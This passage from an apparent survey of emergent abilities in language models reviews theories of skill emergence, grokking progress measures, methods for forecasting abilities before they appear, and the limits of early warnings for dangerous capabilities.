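*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, by Nayak and Varshney (2024), applies a similar idea to model size. In their theory, a model learns concepts from texts and builds skills from concepts. It can learn a concept from a text once it knows all the other concepts in that text. The number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its size. Skills come in levels, and an advanced skill also requires certain skills from the level below.

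Nayak and Varshney treat two skills of the same level as linked if the training text has combined them often enough, through different pairs of concepts. They assume that a model able to combine skill A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. The model can then do a task if all the skills the task requires lie in one connected cluster.

For S skills and a probability p that any two are linked, a large cluster appears when p exceeds 1/S, which means about one link per skill. The share γ of skills in the cluster satisfies

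γ = 1 − e^(−pSγ)

and the accuracy on a task that needs m skills is at least γ^m. For a task that needs five skills, this gives:

| Average links per skill | Skills in the large cluster | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

Whether the model undergoes a transition depends on which quantity defines emergence. The size of the largest cluster has a critical point at one link per skill, but the number of links changes smoothly through that point. Arora and Goyal define emergence by how many skills a model can combine with an acceptable error rate, and Nayak and Varshney point out that there is no transition under that definition. Liao and colleagues, like Nayak and Varshney, use the size of the largest cluster, but they plot it against the number of texts per skill. They find a transition in that variable,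 whereas Wei's definition requires one in model size.

In Nayak and Varshney's theory, the shape of the curve also depends on the task. The curve rises steeply if a task uses skills of one level. If the task mixes many levels, the separate rises merge into a smooth curve, and if the levels form distinct groups, the curve has several rises with plateaus between them. The theory can therefore reproduce almost any shape of curve unless someone independently measures which skills a task needs, and Nayak and Varshney chose the numbers of skills and levels in their examples themselves. The assumption that combinations carry over is also doubtful, because experiments on skill composition have found that some arrangements of the same operations are much harder than others.

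### What determines the order of learning

In the quantization model, frequency alone sets the order. Minniti and colleagues revise this by adding difficulty. They derive from the gradient rule that

time to learn a quantum ∝ κ/p

where p is the share of examples that need the quantum and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. A network that has to compute x^8, for instance, may find it easier to learn squaring first and then apply it three times.

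Minniti and colleagues tested this on bit puzzles in which the answer to a "child" puzzle depended on the answer to a simpler "parent". When children appeared 1.1 times as often as parents, the network learned the parents first. When children appeared five times as often, it learned most of them before the parents, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parents. Changing the frequencies changed the order, as a data-based theory would predict. But κ also depends on how effectively the gradient moves the network towards the skill, so the revised theory is no longer about data alone. They haven't yet tested the revised theory on a large language model.

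*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that real language models learn tasks in a similar order. The study followed models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of training. It recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each of 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, capitalizing it or translating it. Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlations between their orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. The models learned copying early and translation later.

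Tasks appeared in a similar order even in models trained on very different text. Amber learned mainly from ordinary language and Crystal from a mixture with much more code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. This could be because all large bodies of text share the relevant structure, or because transformers trained by gradient descent learn the same tasks easily. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers set the threshold relative to each model's own best score, and when a task appeared varied from model to model.

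Liu, Sun and colleagues also built tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. Some of this follows from the scoring, because if two steps succeed independently and equally often, each has to reach about 89% before the combination reaches 80%. More surprisingly, the combined task came before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in 3. All three of those involved giving a word's first letter. They suggest that a model doesn't always build a combined skill from the parts a researcher has in mind.

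### Predictions that hold for any learner

Some predictions of these theories follow from the data alone, while others need an assumption about the learner:

| Prediction | Assumption about the learner |
|---|---|
| A skill that is half as common needs twice as much text to supply the same number of examples | None |
| Nobody can infer a new pair from known pairs alone unless a chain connects them | None |
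| With α at 0.5, learning four times as many quanta halves the remaining loss | It learns the most frequent quanta first |
| A quantum that is half as common takes twice as long to learn | It uses plain gradient descent, and the quanta are equally difficult |
| An ability arrives in a jump | It has each quantum completely or not at all |
| Connected skills can be combined | It can follow chains of links reliably |

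The predictions that need no assumption set limits on what is possible, but they don't imply that a particular network will learn something as soon as the data allow it.

The best test of a data-only theory is to keep the data fixed and change the learner. *Physics of Skill Learning* does this for the quantization model. With plain gradient descent, a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the time needed to learn n quanta grows as n^(α+1). Optimizers related to Adam can complete one skill after another at a constant rate, and the time then grows only as n. With α at 0.5, halving the remaining loss would take eight times as many steps if time grows as n^(α+1), and four times as many if it grows as n. The paper also trains networks on the 500 puzzles with different settings of Adam, and the best settings tended to give exponents between the two predictions. The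 slope of the scaling law therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

How suddenly a model learns depends on its architecture as well as the data, since adding a layer or changing the type of attention can turn a gradual improvement into a jump. The timing also varies with the random seed.

A theory based only on data can estimate how many examples of a skill a body of text contains, and sometimes how that number changes with the structure of the language. Predicting the training step at which the skill appears also requires knowing how much the network learns from each example. Nayak and Varshney leave training time out of their theory.

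Data alone also can't explain why the larger GPT-3 models could add and the smaller ones couldn't. The quantization model allows for such differences by making an assumption about networks, that each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too simple, because larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data.

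## Whether new abilities can be predicted before they appear

The six smallest GPT-3 models scored below 1% on three-digit sums, and those scores gave no reason to expect that the largest would get 80% right. Accounts of emergence differ on which measurements of the small models could have predicted this. Predicting a jump is a harder test of these accounts than explaining it afterward, because almost any account can fit a jump that has already happened.

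| Account | What to measure beforehand | What someone could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Phase transition | Parts of the new mechanism, or another internal order parameter | That an ability is close, even while test scores are flat |
| Measurement | A continuous score on the task | Later scores, by extrapolation |
| Several phenomena | Something different for each kind of jump | Some jumps but not others |
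| Scaling laws and skills | Excess entropy | Average competence, but not when a particular skill arrives |
| Gradient training | Slow growth in the relevant weights | When the jump comes in that run |
| Change in the best solution | Loss and complexity of the competing solutions | How much data the ability needs |
| Structure of the data | How often the text calls for a skill | Roughly the order in which skills appear |

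Randomness in training limits all these forecasting methods. If when an ability appears depends on the random seed, a forecast made before training can give only probabilities, and a forecast for a particular run has to use measurements from that run.

### Hidden progress during grokking

Grokking is a good place to look for early signs of a new ability because the test score gives none. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what the symbols meant only from the table. It got nearly all the entries in the training half of the table right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000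 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

How long a network takes to generalise depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another table, when networks trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. A network that has memorised its examples can therefore look the same whether it will soon generalise or never will.

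Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a difference inside the network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers, and then worked out how the finished network did it. It places each number n on a circle at an angle of 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. To score a candidate answer c for the sum of a and b, the network computes

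cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct. One value of k isn't enough, because some wrong candidate always gets a cosine of 0.998. The network adds up the cosines for five values of k, and the near misses fall on different candidates for each value, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five. When the researchers removed everything except these five frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse.

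This gave them two ways to track the mechanism through training. The restricted loss is measured with only the five frequencies kept, and it falls as the mechanism forms. The excluded loss is measured on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises, and the excluded loss falls along with the training loss |
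| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, as the mechanism forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorised solution |

The mechanism had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. This supports the gradient-training account and matches the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found on bit puzzles. But nobody could have used these measures to forecast the drop, because computing them requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when grokking will occur. Their explanation relies on weight decay or some other regularisation, without which their networks did not grok. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so something else must have ended that plateau.

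The theory has done better at predicting what happens when conditions change. Varma and colleagues (2023, as described by Barez and colleagues) explained grokking much as Huang and colleagues did, by competition between memorising and a general rule. Varma's group predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it trained further on too little data, and experiments confirmed this.

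### Warning signs in language models

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for grokking in the training of OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through only part of its network. It identifies training passages on which the loss has fallen and stayed low, then checks when the model's answers to benchmark questions become consistently correct. Berti and colleagues list monitoring tokens' routes through the network as one method for forecasting abilities. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown the numerical results on grokking to apply to large-scale pretraining.

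There is evidence, though, that mechanisms in language models can form before the abilities they support. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before a model's accuracy on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. In another case, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was still on a plateau.

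Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers start with an ability they know appeared and search earlier checkpoints for signs of it. The same signs might also occur in training runs where the ability never appears.

To test whether a new ability can be predicted, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, fixed the forecasts in advance and added control runs in which the ability could not develop. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for the random seed, on an artificial language containing repeated passages. They learned to use induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was a first-layer head beginning to attend to the previous token. It appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and the runs showed it in almost exactly the same order as they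 acquired the ability. A drop in the training loss predicted this order equally well but came only about 50 steps before the ability.

Howe then fixed a rule predicting that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the sign. The rule was right in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs on a new language. It gave no false alarms in control runs on text without repetition. But when Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, the sign appeared in all ten runs in which the network could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying.

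The fixed gap also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, because the gap became 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. It predicted that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning, and it was right in all five runs at a new learning rate. But this forecast is much less precise. For a warning at step 5,500, the range runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which covers most of the variation between the original 30 runs.

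The previous-token head began to form before the induction head in Howe's runs and in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. This seems to conflict with the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which the previous-token head forms last. Howe's sign marks only an early stage of that head's formation, and the theory may still hold for its own simplified task, but a forecaster who relied on it for these models would have monitored the wrong part of the network.

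### Forecasts from models that still fail

Another approach is to ask what a model could do with a little help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, consider the case in which every available model is still guessing, so there is no trend in the scores to extend. They found that fine-tuning on a task moves the threshold towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. Their method has four steps:

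1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data, D.
2. Describe the scores with a bent line, score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the rise and E is the loss at which the rise begins.
3. Describe how the threshold moves with the data as E = k × (log D)^α + C, and fit both formulas together.
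4. Reduce D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters to make forecasts, and versions with 7 and 13 billion to check them. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in training computation |
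|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times ahead |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, which is a generous margin. By the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by 0.1 takes about five and a half times as much computation, a larger increase than the longest forecast in the table covered. The comparison is rough because OpenLLaMA was trained on different text from Chinchilla. Many of the forecasts that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were much closer than 0.1.

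Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. They note that, for abilities that have already begun to appear, OpenAI predicted performance across a 1,000-fold increase in computation.

The method works because small models that all score at chance still differ in how readily they learn the task. This is evidence against any account in which nothing relevant exists below the threshold. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability that is already there, so it remains unclear what the threshold is. MMLU and CommonsenseQA still showed a threshold when they scored the models by the probability of the correct answer, so the method's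 success doesn't mean that the jump is an artifact of scoring.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

The measurement account implies that a smooth score should be easy to extrapolate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had proposed that account, later found with other colleagues that this is only partly true. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces each step in calculating a multiple-choice score for five model families. The evaluation software starts with the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer, out of everything it might write. It then divides this by the total probability of the listed options and checks whether the correct option has the highest probability.

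The researchers measured how closely each question's score tracked training computation. On a test of school science, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they scored the model by the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided that answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Accuracy tracked computation even less closely. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the lost correlation.

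The cause is probability moving among the wrong answers. If a model gives the correct option 40% and divides the rest equally among three others, it gets the question right. If it gives the other 60% to a single wrong option, it gets the question wrong. A larger model can even become more likely to write the correct answer and still lose the mark, as in this invented example:

| | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Result |
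|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | Right |
| Larger model | 10% | 15% | 2% | 2% | Wrong |

The larger model may have learned what sort of answer fits, which makes plausible wrong answers more likely as well as the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these shifts don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. Forecasting a score would therefore also require forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

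In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by measuring how well a model predicts each token of an expert's worked solution, instead of testing its final answer. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step. The researchers combine the predictions into 80 measures, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain, and use early checkpoints to choose the measure that extrapolates best.

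The new measures were tested on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Using checkpoints up to step 80,000, they predicted accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1,400,000, about 18 times further into training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. On MMLU, their error was 0.1 points. The new measures gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, and either loss or computation did better on the other five.

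This is the most accurate long-range forecast of the three, but the task was easier than Snell's. Fitting a curve from a measure to accuracy requires accuracy to have started changing, so the method can't predict when a completely flat score will start to rise. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the measures themselves over a fourfold increase in pretraining, with small errors, but did not predict accuracy. Smooth progress on the steps of a solution still fits the measurement account well.

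### Fast progress in frontier models

The leading models of 2026 have produced some of the steepest rises in ability yet. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had risen sharply. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It estimated that the model's gain in exploiting software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear.

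ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and what it has to do there. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the same setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

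Neither case is evidence of a phase transition, because the date isn't a control variable. The models of March and November also differed in training data, training methods and post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant). Scores also depend on the software around a model. ARC Prize also verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points higher than its score with the standard setup.

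Steady progress can also look like a jump on a percentage scale. If the odds of success a little more than double each month, a score of 1% in March becomes 4% in May, 16% in July, 46% in September and 79% in November. This sequence has no critical point. Similarly, a gain seven months ahead of trend departs from a line that was already rising, though it could still leave defenders badly unprepared.

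Plotting the same models against their size or training computation wouldn't help much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods let a new model do far more than an older one trained with the same computation, both sit at the same point on the horizontal axis, and the new ability seems to appear without warning. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but the amount used to train a model is, on its own, a poor guide to what it can do.

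Post-training adds to the problem because it can raise a model's scores considerably without any change in pretraining computation, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. That study therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models reach at a given level of pretraining, instead of a single expected score. Pretraining loss has the same weakness as a predictor, because it is measured before post-training. Clean comparisons require checkpoints from one training run, or models of several sizes trained the same way. Developers can make those comparisons, but outsiders mostly see finished models that differ in many ways at once.

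### Warnings before a dangerous ability

Prediction matters for safety because a developer who could tell that a dangerous ability was close would have time to secure the model or stop training it. The measurement account gives the strongest reason to expect such early warning. Breaking into a computer system takes many steps, and a model's reliability on each step can improve for a long time before the model completes the whole attack. Testers can score the steps separately, or sample enough attempts to detect a success rate of one in ten thousand.

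The gradient-training account also suggests that prediction may be possible, but only for someone who knows which internal quantity to track. On the phase-transition view, predictability depends on the kind of transition. If a mechanism forms in parts, the early parts may be detectable before the ability appears. In a first-order transition like the one Lavie and colleagues derived for copying, the best solution jumps without passing through a partial version, so there may be little to detect beforehand. Arora and Goyal's theory is the least reassuring, because it allows a rare, dangerous skill to appear without noticeably changing the average loss. If emergence is several phenomena, predicting them all will require more than one warning sign.

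So far, the evidence for internal warnings comes from abilities whose mechanisms researchers already understood. Nobody knows which component would play the role of the previous-token head in a model learning to design cyberattacks. Howe also tried a general warning signal that required no knowledge of the task. It seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it failed in a repeat planned in advance because it raised alarms in runs that never generalised. Howe also notes that developers of frontier models usually train each model once, so they have no control runs for measuring false alarms.

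Fine-tuning and stepwise scoring are more practical today because they don't require knowing the mechanism. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less informative for agents that must combine many skills. A developer would also need examples of the dangerous task, and a forecast based on pretraining loss could miss abilities gained in post-training. Another kind of forecast applies to finished models. Barez and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to predict the risk of rare harmful outputs across up to 1,000 times as many queries. This method can predict that a behaviour will appear when a model is widely used, but not that the next model will acquire it.

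How often developers test also matters. In Howe's runs, the warning came only in about the last sixth of the wait before the ability appeared. If the warning for a more dangerous ability came equally late, a developer who tested a model each time its training doubled in length would have about a one-in-four chance of testing after the warning appeared but before the ability did.
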